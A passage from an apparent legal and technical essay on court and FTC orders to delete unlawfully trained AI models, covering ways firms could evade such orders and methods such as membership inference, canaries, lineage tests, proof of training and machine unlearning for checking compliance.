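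Litigation can delay deletion further. Everalbum could keep a model it had been ordered to delete as evidence for a pending lawsuit, as long as it described the model to the FTC and destroyed it once the duty to preserve it ended. The exception permits only storage, not continued sale, but a firm could still misuse a stored model. Everalbum may not have needed the exception, because Weil reports that the company settled a class action over the same photos in February 2021.

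### Rebuilding only what the order names

Selective retraining means rebuilding only the models or parts that an order names, and keeping the value the unlawful data added to the rest. How much a firm can keep depends on how the order defines the models it covers. The FTC's order against Everalbum defined them by their data, so it covered every system built with the photos, including the one that served both the app and the business product. An order that named only the app's face recognition would not have covered the business product.

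Ring's order covers only models developed "from review and annotation" of certain old recordings. It would not cover a model trained on unlabelled recordings from the same cameras. No evidence has emerged that Ring had such a model. But developers now do much of their training on unlabelled material, so a clause like this could fail to cover most of what a modern model learned.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) between authors and Anthropic over pirated books specifies, by collection, which files the company must destroy. According to Mukherjee and Chang, Judge Alsup had questioned why it did not require Anthropic to delete copies from a third pirated collection, Books3. Because Anthropic may keep its scans, it loses nothing by destroying a pirated copy of a book it has also bought and scanned. The Authors Guild notes that the court counted the destruction as a benefit to the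 class, but the benefit to authors is probably small.

The destruction clause also covers "any copies that originate from the torrented copies". An author could argue that this includes the weights of a model that memorised a pirated book. But the clause is headed "Dataset Destruction Obligations", and the authors gave up their claims over past "training, research, development, and production of AI models". If Anthropic trained a research model on the files, the authors could hardly demand that it destroy the model once the release takes effect. That model might help Anthropic build a commercial one even if it were never sold itself.

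### Training a successor on the condemned model

Distillation lets a firm move much of one model's skill into another without copying the weights. The firm can also save the original model's answers as a synthetic dataset and train on them later.

Distilling a model can be very cheap. In 2023 Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a small chatbot, for less than $600 by fine-tuning a Meta model on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six smaller models, which it made by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on answers from its R1 model. Neither group was evading an order, and there is no public record of a firm distilling a model because it expected to lose the original. A distilled model is usually weaker than the original, but in the worked example it would need to earn only about $2.6 million a month, after costs, for the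 firm to break even on the offence.

Whether an order covers the new model depends on its wording. The Cambridge Analytica order reached algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the data, which plausibly includes a distilled model. Everalbum's order covers models "developed" using the data, and a firm could argue that it developed the new model using only the old model's answers. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) quotes the Rite Aid order, which required the deletion of "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from the shoppers' data. This wording is the safest of the three because it also names derived data. Under its own order, Everalbum could have argued for keeping a synthetic dataset, which is not a model, an algorithm or information collected from a user.

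The Ring and Everalbum deletion clauses also give the firm 90 days to destroy the models without requiring it to stop using them during that time. A firm could spend those days generating training data with them. An order could prevent this by banning training on the model's outputs from the day the firm receives notice.

### Keeping what the engineers learned

A firm that deletes a model keeps what it learned by building it. Everalbum's engineers, for example, presumably learned from the systems they discarded before building the one the company sold.

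Some of this knowledge can be stored in software. When OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, it trained a simple filter on examples of good writing, including a collection of online books, and used it to choose web pages for the model's training data. If a firm built such a filter with pirated books, it could delete the books and every language model trained on them, then use the filter to choose lawful text. The Everalbum order's wording might cover the filter, which is an algorithm developed "in part using" the unlawful data. It might also cover a new model if the firm had chosen its design through tests on that data. No court has ruled on how far "in part" goes, and on the broadest reading a firm could never build a similar product again.

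Courts have more experience with this problem in trade secret cases, where a departing employee can hand back the documents but can't forget them. Mukherjee and Chang cite *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining* (1965), in which an appeals court upheld a head-start injunction, a ban that takes away the time the firm saved but leaves it with the knowledge. The right length for such a ban would be hard to estimate for AI models, and even a few months could use up a large part of a model's useful life.

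### Moving the model to somebody else

Orders usually still apply after a firm is sold. In the Ring case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia defined the defendant as Ring "and its successors and assigns", and the order also binds people who act in concert with Ring and have received notice of the order. Everalbum had to tell the FTC within 14 days of a merger, sale, dissolution or bankruptcy filing that affected its obligations. It remained bound by its order after renaming itself Paravision in September 2021.

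These clauses work less well when a firm transfers its model before the order is made, or transfers only a copy. A firm could license its weights to a friendly company, which would not be its successor and, without notice of the order, would not be a participant in breaking it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection had not been accused of unlawful training. But an order made later against a start-up in its position would bind a company that had already been paid for its model and had lost most of the people who built it.

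The OkCupid case had the same gap, although nothing was transferred to avoid an order. The settlement did not bind Clarifai, which held the models. Clarifai reported deleting them, but The Next Web points out that versions could survive through licences to other companies or in derived models.

Insolvency can leave nobody to obey an order, as happened with Cambridge Analytica. That order required a list of everyone who had received the data but did not bind all of them. A bankruptcy trustee also has a duty to raise money for creditors, and a model may be the most valuable asset left to sell. Lee argues that deletion can burden innocent parties, and a buyer who paid a fair price for the model would be one of them.

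### Publishing the weights

Once a developer has let the public download its weights, no order against the developer can recall them. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft released a model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew it because it had not tested the model for toxic output. By then, people had already downloaded and reshared it. Microsoft also could not withdraw its copyright permission, because it had used the Apache licence, which makes that permission "perpetual" and "irrevocable".

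An open licence does not make an unlawfully trained model lawful. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, the developer had no right to license that copy. But the novelist would have to find the people who copied the weights and sue them one by one.

Publication is a less attractive way to keep money. Once a developer gives its model away, rivals can sell access to it, so the developer will probably earn much less than $10 million a month. It keeps its reputation, though, and can sell support or customised versions. An order may forbid the developer from downloading the model again, but its customers can keep running their copies and paying it for advice. Publication is better at defeating the remedy than at preserving profit, so it is most useful to a firm that expects to lose the model anyway.

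Gagnon and colleagues propose licences that would let a developer withdraw permission from all users at once. The developer would have to act in good faith to prevent harm or liability, and give users time to switch (30 days in their example). They concede that the licence text alone would be unlikely to reach everyone downstream. The proposal also depends on the developer wanting to withdraw permission, and a firm that publishes a model to put it beyond a court's reach would choose a different licence.

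### Certifying that deletion is infeasible

Ring's chief executive could certify, on the advice of experts the company chose, that deleting a model was "technically infeasible". The outside assessments that the order requires every two years cover Ring's privacy and security programme, so the assessors do not have to review that claim.

The exception has no end date, unlike Everalbum's permission to keep a model as evidence. If Ring certified that it could not delete a model, the deletion clause did not require it to try again after rebuilding its systems. No public document shows that Ring used the exception. A firm that expected such a clause would have a reason to make more products depend on each model, because it could then more easily swear that removing the model is infeasible.

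### The advantage of not knowing

A firm that keeps no record of its training data is harder to convict. Suppose that in the worked example, the enforcer has a 50% chance of proving the offence with good records but only 25% with poor ones. With poor records and full deletion in month 3, the developer expects $187.5 million without distilling anything or lying to anyone. That is the same amount it would expect if it had kept good records and retained half the model.

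Under Ring's order, a firm can still benefit from poor records after conviction, because it has nothing to delete if the records are too poor to make any affected model "reasonably identifiable".

A firm that says it cannot identify its unlawful data is often telling the truth. In *A.I.'s un-learning problem* (Pastis, 2023), computer scientist Anasse Bari points out that developers may be unable to tell which data was unlawful because they scrape it from sites that never had permission to publish it. Large companies can also lose track of data they collected themselves. In 2022 Facebook engineers told a court-appointed investigator that they did not know where the company kept everything it held about a user. Enforcers cannot easily tell whether a firm neglected its records or deliberately left them disorganised.

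Deletion orders can also favor firms that keep good records. A firm that knows which data went into which model can give up one model and prove that the others weren't affected, while a firm without records may lose them all. Everalbum's order had no "reasonably identifiable" limit, and the company had to swear that it had destroyed every affected model. Under such an order, a firm that couldn't tell which models were affected would have to delete all the doubtful ones or risk perjury.

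Both arguments are right, and which one prevails depends on what else the firm has to lose. In the example, a developer with records expects to lose half of $210 million, or $105 million. Without records, it has a one-in-four chance of losing the $210 million and any other models it can't prove are clean. Keeping records is therefore the better choice only if those other models are worth more than $210 million. A large developer with many products would probably keep them. A start-up with one model has nothing more to lose, so it does better without records. If the order uses Ring's wording, neither firm has much reason to keep them.

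American procedural rules let a court presume that training logs were unfavourable to a developer if it destroyed them after it should have foreseen a lawsuit. Mukherjee and Chang object that this does not cover a developer that designed its training so that the evidence was never created. They would have courts put the burden of proof on the developer instead.

### Presuming that successors are tainted

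The proposal borrows a rule from American criminal procedure. If the police search a house illegally, a court excludes what they found, and usually also any later evidence it led them to, which lawyers call the "fruit of the poisonous tree". The rule stops the police from profiting from an illegal search. In the proposal, the tree is a model that a court has found was trained unlawfully, and the fruit is any later model "principally derived" from it.

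The copyright owner would first need a ruling that the original training infringed and was not fair use. The owner would then have to offer initial evidence that the later model came mainly from the weights or outputs of the original or of another tainted successor. If the later model's developer could not then prove that the model had an independent history or that the taint had been cured, the court would choose a remedy. The options would range from a ban on one component or a head-start injunction, to royalties, to destruction in exceptional cases.

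Patent law already has a similar rule for patented manufacturing processes that outsiders can't observe. A patent owner who makes a sufficient initial showing can require the manufacturer to prove that it used a different process. The same reasoning fits AI training well, since only the developer has the logs. Such a rule would also weaken the incentive not to know, because a developer without records could no longer win by pointing to the lack of proof.

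The proposal deals best with distillation and synthetic data. It does not cover design lessons, because a model that experienced engineers build from scratch does not derive from the old model's weights or outputs. It also does not cover income a firm earned before replacing the model.

Requiring a court ruling leaves a larger gap. Anthropic settled before trial, and no defendant in the FTC's deletion cases litigated to a judgment. A developer worried about its successor models would have another reason to settle, because a settlement normally leaves no finding for the next claimant to use. The clearest U.S. candidate for a poisonous tree is Ross Intelligence's legal search system, after the Third Circuit's ruling of September 2026, but Ross had closed years earlier and has no known successor models. Even a ruling would bind only the losing developer and those closely connected with it, so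 an unrelated company that had distilled the model could demand its own hearing on whether the original training was unlawful.

It is also unclear where tracing stops. The test depends on whether a "material portion" of the new model's data came from a tainted one, but it doesn't give a number. Suppose a court sets the threshold at 30%, and each new model takes half of its training data from its predecessor. If the court looks at one link at a time, every link exceeds the threshold, and the tenth model is presumptively tainted even though only about 0.2% of its data descends from the first. If the court measures descent from the first model instead, the third model's share is 25%, which is below the threshold. A developer could then avoid the presumption by adding one extra generation. Mukherjee and Chang would also have courts consider how important the borrowed data was, which is sensible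 but makes the result harder to predict.

Text written by chatbots is now all over the web, so a developer that collects web pages will take in the outputs of models it has never used. The "material portion" wording would probably protect it. A research group that trains in good faith, mainly on a published set of another model's answers, is more exposed because it can't prove that its model has an independent history and may not have the money to retrain. Under the proposal, commercial use of a tainted model's outputs could also lead to a claim. Read literally, this might cover a shop that sells greeting cards written by a chatbot.

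Mukherjee and Chang answer that courts could lower damages for innocent infringers and limit orders to the affected components. These changes would soften the penalty, but the innocent developer would still have to pay for the proof. They also discuss copyright scholar Mark Lemley's test for when an earlier infringement should count against a later, non-infringing product. The test depends on the wrongdoer's state of mind, how easily owners could catch infringing products, and how much the later product added of its own. They reject it for AI because intentions are hard to determine when many people and automated systems handle the data.

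That seems too pessimistic about the cases that matter most. If a developer receives a complaint in March and starts generating a training set from the disputed model in April, its intention isn't hard to infer if its logs survive. Asking what the developer knew would also spare the research group. But a friendly company with a copy of the model would claim that it knew nothing, so the presumption should probably apply automatically to the original developer and its affiliates, and to outsiders only once they have notice of the claim. Outsiders could then safely copy the model's skills until they had notice, and they would have the most time where the owner was slow to sue.

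## Can anyone check that a model is gone and that its successor is clean?

Making a developer prove that its new model is clean helps only if somebody can judge the proof. After a deletion order, an enforcer may need to know whether the firm destroyed every copy of the weights, kept the unlawful data out of the replacement, and built the replacement without using the deleted model. A firm could do one of these things without the others. For example, it could destroy every copy after distilling the model into a new one, or it could start again from random weights and train on the same pirated books.

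The destruction of every copy is the hardest to establish, because a copy could be on any disk the firm or its staff have ever used. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on a portable drive. No test of the replacement can rule out a hidden or forgotten copy. An enforcer can search the firm's storage, read its access logs and question its engineers, but it can only search the places it knows about.

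### Sworn statements, assessors and penalties

For now, enforcers mostly rely on firms' own sworn statements and compliance reports, which the FTC's orders require. Clarifai gave its statements without an order requiring them.

A sworn statement exposes the person who signs it to prosecution for perjury, which may deter an executive more than a fine deters the company. But an executive who receives an incomplete list of copies from the engineers can sign a false statement in good faith. Certification also failed in the Cambridge Analytica case, where the data, or models based on it, still existed after Facebook had been assured of their deletion.

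Outside assessors, such as those for Ring and Facebook, mostly review a firm's privacy programme as a whole. An assessor who reads policies and samples records could easily miss a copied file.

Penalties for breach work only if somebody discovers the breach. Everalbum faced $43,280 per violation. If a court counted each day of secret use as one violation, a year's use would cost $15.8 million, compared with the $120 million a year that the model in the worked example earns. A court might count violations more harshly, and the executive who lied could go to prison. Still, the enforcer would probably need a whistleblower, a leak or an unrelated lawsuit to learn that the copy existed.

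No regulator, court or company appears to have published an independent audit of a model deletion. The closest is the compliance report that Paravision wrote about itself in 2022. There is also no agreed method for such an audit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists both the verification of training data and model disgorgement as unsolved.

### Testing whether a model trained on an item

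Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. It works because a model usually assigns a slightly higher probability to text it has trained on than it otherwise would.

In the strongest form of the test, the tester trains many reference models, some with the item in their training data and some without it, and measures how much probability each one gives the item. The tester then checks which of the two resulting ranges of scores better fits the suspect model's score. Somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as proof of use, and that choice determines the false-positive rate, which is the share of unused items that the test wrongly flags.

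Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the test under close to ideal conditions. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, whose developer has released its training data and the order in which the data was used. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one from each pair, and repeated a late stage of training with the chosen documents inserted. They compared the result with the developer's own run of that stage, which used the same data apart from the substitutions and was a better reference than any real investigator would have.

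Even so, at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the new documents that the model had seen once. Suppose an investigator uses it to screen 100,000 documents, of which the developer used 200. The test correctly flags about 8 of them, and it also flags about 998 of the 99,800 that the developer never touched. More than 99 in 100 accusations would be false. In general, the share of flagged documents that the developer really used is

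$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of all screened documents that the developer used, $T$ is the share of those that the test catches, and $F$ is the false-positive rate. If the developer used 5% of the documents, 17% of the flags are right, and if it used half of them, 79% are right. A court can't simply look up $\pi$, because how much the developer took is often what the parties are arguing about.

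A stricter cut-off doesn't help with this version of the test. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught only 0.19% of the used documents, so a larger share of its flags were wrong. A refined version, which allows for how much the score varies within each document, caught 2.9% at that rate. In the example, that would still mean about 17 wrong flags for every right one.

With a separate cut-off for each source, the test detected 52% of posts from a question-and-answer site but only 5.5% of scientific papers. It detected 79% of papers that the model had seen eight times. So an author whose book appears many times in a dataset has a much better chance of proving it than an author whose book appears once.

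*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and much larger experiment that also found a real but weak signal. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. When a model had passed through its data once, as is common in large training runs, the test scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one experiment, 287 of the 1,000 items that the test rated most likely to be training data were not. Changing only the order of the training data could also flip the test's predictions for many individual items.

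### Why the false-positive rate is usually unknown

Those researchers at least knew the false-positive rate, because they had trained the models themselves. Zhang, Das and colleagues (*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, 2024) argue that nobody can know it for a commercial model. To measure it, a tester would have to retrain the model without the disputed item, which requires the developer's full dataset and a very large budget.

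The usual shortcut is to see how often the test flags documents published after the model's training ended. But later documents discuss later events, so the model may respond to them differently for reasons unrelated to training. Unpublished drafts are a flawed comparison too, because a model can learn details of the published version from other texts. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on the books would still give more probability to the Harry Potter version, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him.

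For similar reasons, output that resembles a work is weak evidence that a developer used that work. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that a model retrained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman might still produce pictures that look like him. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reports that a high membership score can also come from a near-copy of the item. Long verbatim passages are much stronger evidence, but most works in a dataset can't be extracted verbatim.

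A developer that expects a test can paraphrase the text before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, fine-tuned models on paraphrases and then ran nine membership tests with the original texts. The tests worked much less well, although the models had kept the content. They also note that Judge Alsup's ruling in the Anthropic case relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. For now, a court that can order a developer to hand over its files can get better evidence from them than from any of these tests.

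### Testing for a whole collection

An enforcer checking a replacement model has an easier job than an author who suspects an unfamiliar developer of using their work. The enforcer already knows which collection the firm must not use, so it can test whether the firm used the collection at all, without deciding whether it used each document. When the test combines evidence across the collection, random variation between documents tends to average out.

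In the OLMo experiment, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs. The number of pairs a tester needs in order to detect the use of a collection four times out of five, while accusing an innocent firm one time in twenty, is roughly

$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.84}{d}\right)^2$$

where $d$ is the average extra gain divided by its spread. Banaei and colleagues measured $d$ at 0.71, which gives 13 pairs. With a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, they would have needed 14. With only an earlier published checkpoint, they would have needed 87. Most of the effect also survived the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot.

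Finding no signal in a few hundred pairs would therefore be decent evidence that the firm did not train on the collection in its original wording. But if the firm used only a tenth of the documents, and the spread stayed the same, $d$ would fall to about 0.07 and the tester would need about 1,200 pairs. A firm that reworded the documents might avoid detection altogether.

The comparison documents must also come from the same field. Scientific papers that the researchers had *not* inserted gained about 0.042 on their scale because the model had seen other scientific papers, while inserting a paper added only about 0.023. A firm that replaced pirated novels with licensed ones would presumably raise its model's scores on novels in general, including the pirated ones it had stopped using. A tester who compared novels with news articles could therefore wrongly accuse a firm that had complied.

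### Planting something to look for

A canary is a random string that a data owner hides in its material so that it can later look for traces of the string in a model. It solves the false-positive problem because the owner knows how it chose the string. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. After a model appears, the publisher measures how much probability the model gives the real number and how much it gives other numbers that the publisher might have drawn. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to come out near the top. If the owner accepts a place in the top $k$ of $|X|$ possible strings as proof, the chance of a false accusation is at most

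$$\frac{k}{|X|}$$

whatever else the developer trained on. A place in the top ten of a thousand gives a rate of at most 1%.

This holds only if the number is meaningless and nobody else repeats it, which is why the publisher would hide it in the page's code. The owner must also plant it before the developer collects the data. A developer that strips out random-looking strings will defeat it, and one that collects the page only once may leave too faint a trace, so failing to find a canary proves little. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports good results for less conspicuous canaries, but only in simulations. Separately, an owner can plant a canary mainly to gain a claim.

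### Testing whether one model descends from another

A replacement can be free of the unlawful data and still be a copy of the deleted model with some further training. Lineage tests check for this kind of copying directly and are more reliable than membership tests.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models are related by comparing their weights. The hidden units in a neural network have no natural order, so a developer could shuffle them without changing the model's answers. In a new model, their order depends on the random numbers it started from, and a fine-tuned copy inherits its parent's order. The tester pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, the hundredth unit in one tends to match the hundredth in the other. Unrelated models match at random, so the tester can calculate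 exactly how unlikely the observed pattern would be by chance.

The researchers tried this test on 21 models of the same design, which form 210 pairs. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including one in which the descendant had been trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third as many as its parent. A firm could defeat the test by shuffling the model's units, so the researchers built a second one that compares how two sets of internal signals line up, regardless of the units' order. The second test can handle models of different designs, and it still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Its error rate is not mathematically guaranteed, though it worked properly on the 141 unrelated pairs.

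Both tests classify a distilled model as independent of the original because it starts from its own random weights, so they can't detect distillation, the cheapest way to evade a deletion order.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether one model derives from another without access to the suspect model's weights. Models remember recent training text a little better than older text, and most developers shuffle their data before training. The tester measures the probability the suspect model gives to each passage in a sample of the original model's training text, then checks whether passages from late in the original's training score higher. An unrelated model's scores should not follow that random order, so the false-positive rate is known exactly, as it is with a canary. Unlike a canary, the random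 pattern comes from the developer's ordinary shuffling and doesn't have to be planted in advance.

The test covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing such a strong pattern in an unrelated model was about one in 100 million or less. Several of the versions that came closest to escaping detection had lost a lot of quality. The test also suggested that one widely used research model was trained on a different version of its dataset from the one its developer documented.

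A deletion order can destroy the evidence these tests need. The weight comparison requires the deleted model's weights, and the query test requires its training data in the order it was used, perhaps including the pirated part. Before the firm deletes anything, an enforcer would have to arrange for a trusted party to keep enough of this material. Part of the data is enough for the query test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to reveal all its data could disclose the order of its Wikipedia articles. An enforcer could keep the same list after the firm had destroyed the books. Keeping the weights is riskier, because the deleted model would still exist somewhere.

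An honest firm could also fail the tests. If it retrained from the same random starting weights, or kept the lawful data in its original order, the tests could find a real statistical link to the old model even though the firm had copied nothing. An order should therefore require new random starting weights and a new random data order.

Kuditipudi and colleagues have another test that might help detect distillation. It checks whether a text came from a particular model by repeating the last part of that model's training with the data in a different order, then seeing whether the text is unusually probable under the original. An enforcer could run it on the replacement's training data to look for the deleted model's answers. In a trial with a model of about 7 billion weights, 640 tokens were typically enough to make an innocent explanation unlikely, although the results varied widely. Nobody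 appears to have tried it on a firm's training data, which the firm would have to hand over.

### Checking the training run itself

If a model learned by the ordinary method of small repeated adjustments, its answers cannot show that particular data is gone, as *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) argues. The alternative is to check how the firm made the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this proof of training data. It works roughly like this:

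1. Before training, the developer commits to a random seed that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so that it cannot choose them later to suit its story.
2. During training, it saves regular checkpoints, as large developers usually do anyway.
3. Afterwards, it gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier checks every stretch of the run cheaply. A model briefly memorises what it has just seen, so each checkpoint should remember the preceding stretch of data unusually well.
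5. The verifier repeats a few stretches in full and compares the results.

Identical runs don't give identical weights, because computer hardware introduces small errors. The verifier therefore accepts a stretch if the difference is small compared with the distance the weights moved:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)} < \epsilon$$

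Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the developer's checkpoints before and after the stretch, $\hat{W}_i$ is the verifier's own result, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance.

This can support two of the claims, because the committed starting weights show that the firm did not begin from the deleted model, and the data can be inspected. The checks can take as little as 1.3% of the computing used in training, which would cost about $1 million for a model like GPT-4.

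The method's inventors do not claim that it is secure. They call their tools heuristic and expect a verifier to miss a dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items, so the method is better at detecting large omissions than small ones. Researchers have also found ways to fake the logs in earlier versions with less computation than honest training requires, for instance by choosing starting weights that are already close to the finished model. The committed seed is meant to prevent that. The verifier must also be able to recognise distilled text in the data.

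Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, make forgery harder by having the developer record a fingerprint of its checkpoints on a tamper-evident ledger after each pass through the data. Only then does a random draw decide which stretches the verifier will repeat. If the developer fabricated a share $s$ of the stretches and the verifier repeats $k$ of them, the chance of catching it is at least

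$$1-(1-s)^k$$

To be 95% sure of catching a training run that is 10% fake, the verifier needs to repeat 29 stretches of it. If only 1% is fake, the verifier needs to repeat 299.

The researchers tested this on tiny models of up to 500,000 weights. Their whole procedure cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as training the model again, which would be $117 million to $179 million for a model as expensive to train as GPT-4. Most of that cost came from the verifier's own training run. The repeated stretches, which were mainly responsible for catching cheats, took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. A large developer would probably need a cheaper version that relies mainly on them. *OVIG* (2026) applies a similar approach to fine-tuning, which takes much less computing.

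All this has to be in place before the replacement's training starts. A firm that retrained last year without committing to anything can offer only logs that it could have written afterwards. A firm could also train a clean model for the verifier and serve its customers a different one, so somebody has to check that the model customers use is the one that passed.

### What each method can establish

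| Method | What the enforcer needs | What it can support | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement and inspection | The firm's staff, storage and logs | The firm deleted the copies it listed | Hidden or forgotten copies |
| Membership test on one item | Probabilities from the new model, good reference models | Suspicion, rarely proof | Unknown false-positive rate |
| Membership test on a collection | As above, plus similar unused documents | The firm used the collection, or probably did not | Rewording, use of a small part |
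| Canary | Probabilities from the new model, a string planted in advance | The firm used the data, with a known error rate | Filtering, finding nothing |
| Lineage test from weights | Both models' weights | The firm copied the old weights, with near certainty | Distillation |
| Lineage test from queries | Answers from the new model, the old model's data in order | The same | Heavy further training, probably distillation |
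| Proof of training | Data, code, checkpoints, early commitments, computing power | The firm made the model from the data it listed | Small omissions, forged logs |

A regulator may be able to obtain both the old and the new model, as *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) notes, while an ordinary customer can only send questions to the new one. If the firm cooperates and plans ahead, a regulator could reach high confidence that the replacement did not start from the deleted weights, and fair confidence that the firm did not use the unlawful data on a large scale. Distillation would be harder to rule out, and small amounts of unlawful data harder still.

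A firm that refuses to cooperate can prevent most of these checks. It can withhold its logs, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) says that even ordinary developers may hesitate, for commercial reasons, to reveal their training records. It can also stop its service from returning the probabilities that membership tests and canaries require. The query-based lineage test is the hardest to block because it needs only the model's text output, but the enforcer must already have the old model's training order. The tests that remain can prove a violation but not compliance, which strengthens Mukherjee and Chang's case for putting the burden of proof on the developer.

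Putting the burden of proof on the firm doesn't help with hidden copies, since even an honest firm can't prove that it has none. An enforcer may be most likely to find a hidden copy when somebody uses or leaks it. When a model called Miqu leaked from the French developer Mistral, Zhu and colleagues could confirm from its weights that it descended from Meta's Llama 2, because Meta had published Llama 2's weights. An enforcer could identify a copy of a supposedly deleted model this way only if somebody had kept the means to recognise it.

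## Can the unlawful data be removed without deleting the model?

A firm that has to delete its model and build a clean one pays for training twice. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid the second expense by changing the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the unlawful data. Researchers know how to do this for models whose developers planned for it before training. For large models that already exist, the available methods mostly hide what the model learned from the unlawful data.

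### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the data, so the same data can produce many different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define unlearning by the range of models a procedure could produce and how likely each one is. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full dataset, $F$ the part to be removed and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

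$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in S] = \Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S]$$

The result has the same distribution as a model retrained from the start without $F$. Two models trained on different data can end up with the same weights, so here too an enforcer has to check how the developer made the model.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference, which two numbers control:

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S] + \delta$$

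The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely any outcome can become, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact. Suppose a test for traces of the data wrongly flags 5% of models that never used it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the test can flag at most 5.5% of unlearned models, so an investigator learns almost nothing from it. With $\varepsilon = 3$, it could flag nearly all of them, so the guarantee offers almost no protection.

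Researchers can prove such limits for simple models like logistic regression, which, unlike large neural networks, have a single best set of weights. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all the proven methods are for models that sort things into categories and don't carry over easily to models that generate text or images.

A developer can also limit the influence of each item in advance by adding noise during training, a technique called differential privacy. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) calls it in many ways the gold standard, though untested on the largest models. Bourtoule and colleagues object that a small influence is still not zero. The guarantee also weakens for groups of items, because $\varepsilon$, which sets the limit on influence, grows in proportion to the size of the group. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for one book, it is 10 for a hundred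 books, which could then make a given training outcome up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely. So differential privacy can protect one author's book but gives no useful guarantee for a pirated library.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues achieve exact unlearning by limiting how much of the model each item can affect:

1. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, with each item in only one of them.
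2. It trains a separate sub-model on each shard.
3. Within a shard it adds the data in slices, saving a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. In use, the sub-models answer together, for example by majority vote.
5. To remove an item, the developer goes back to the checkpoint from before that item's slice and retrains only that sub-model.

Suppose training costs $80 million and the developer uses 20 shards of equal size. Each sub-model costs $4 million to train, so removing one item costs at most that much. But each sub-model learns from only a twentieth of the data. If doubling the data cuts the error rate by a tenth, and a single model trained on all the data would be wrong 10% of the time, each sub-model would be wrong about 16% of the time. Voting recovers some of the loss, because the sub-models don't all make the same mistakes.

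In experiments with 20 shards and 50 slices, handling eight removal requests on a dataset of shopping records was 4.6 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image recognition task, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from an already trained model cut that loss to about two points, but the developer would then need to be sure that the starting model had not been trained on unlawful data.

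The saving also disappears when the unlawful items are scattered. If $k$ items fall at random into 20 shards, the expected number of shards affected is

$$20 \times (1 - 0.95^k)$$

If training data is split at random into 20 shards, each used to train its own sub-model, removing ten items means retraining about eight sub-models, and removing a hundred means retraining nearly all 20. A developer that mixed a pirated library into its data would therefore have to retrain everything. Achille and colleagues suggest putting each source in its own shard, which the developer can then drop with almost no extra work. They warn that a sub-model trained on one narrow source may perform poorly.

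Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language models in *FlexOlmo*. They trained a base model with 7 billion weights on public web text and froze it. They then trained a separate module alongside it for each of seven other collections, including news, code and Reddit posts. No module used another's data, so removing a module removes all the influence of its collection. When they removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and barely changed on other tasks.

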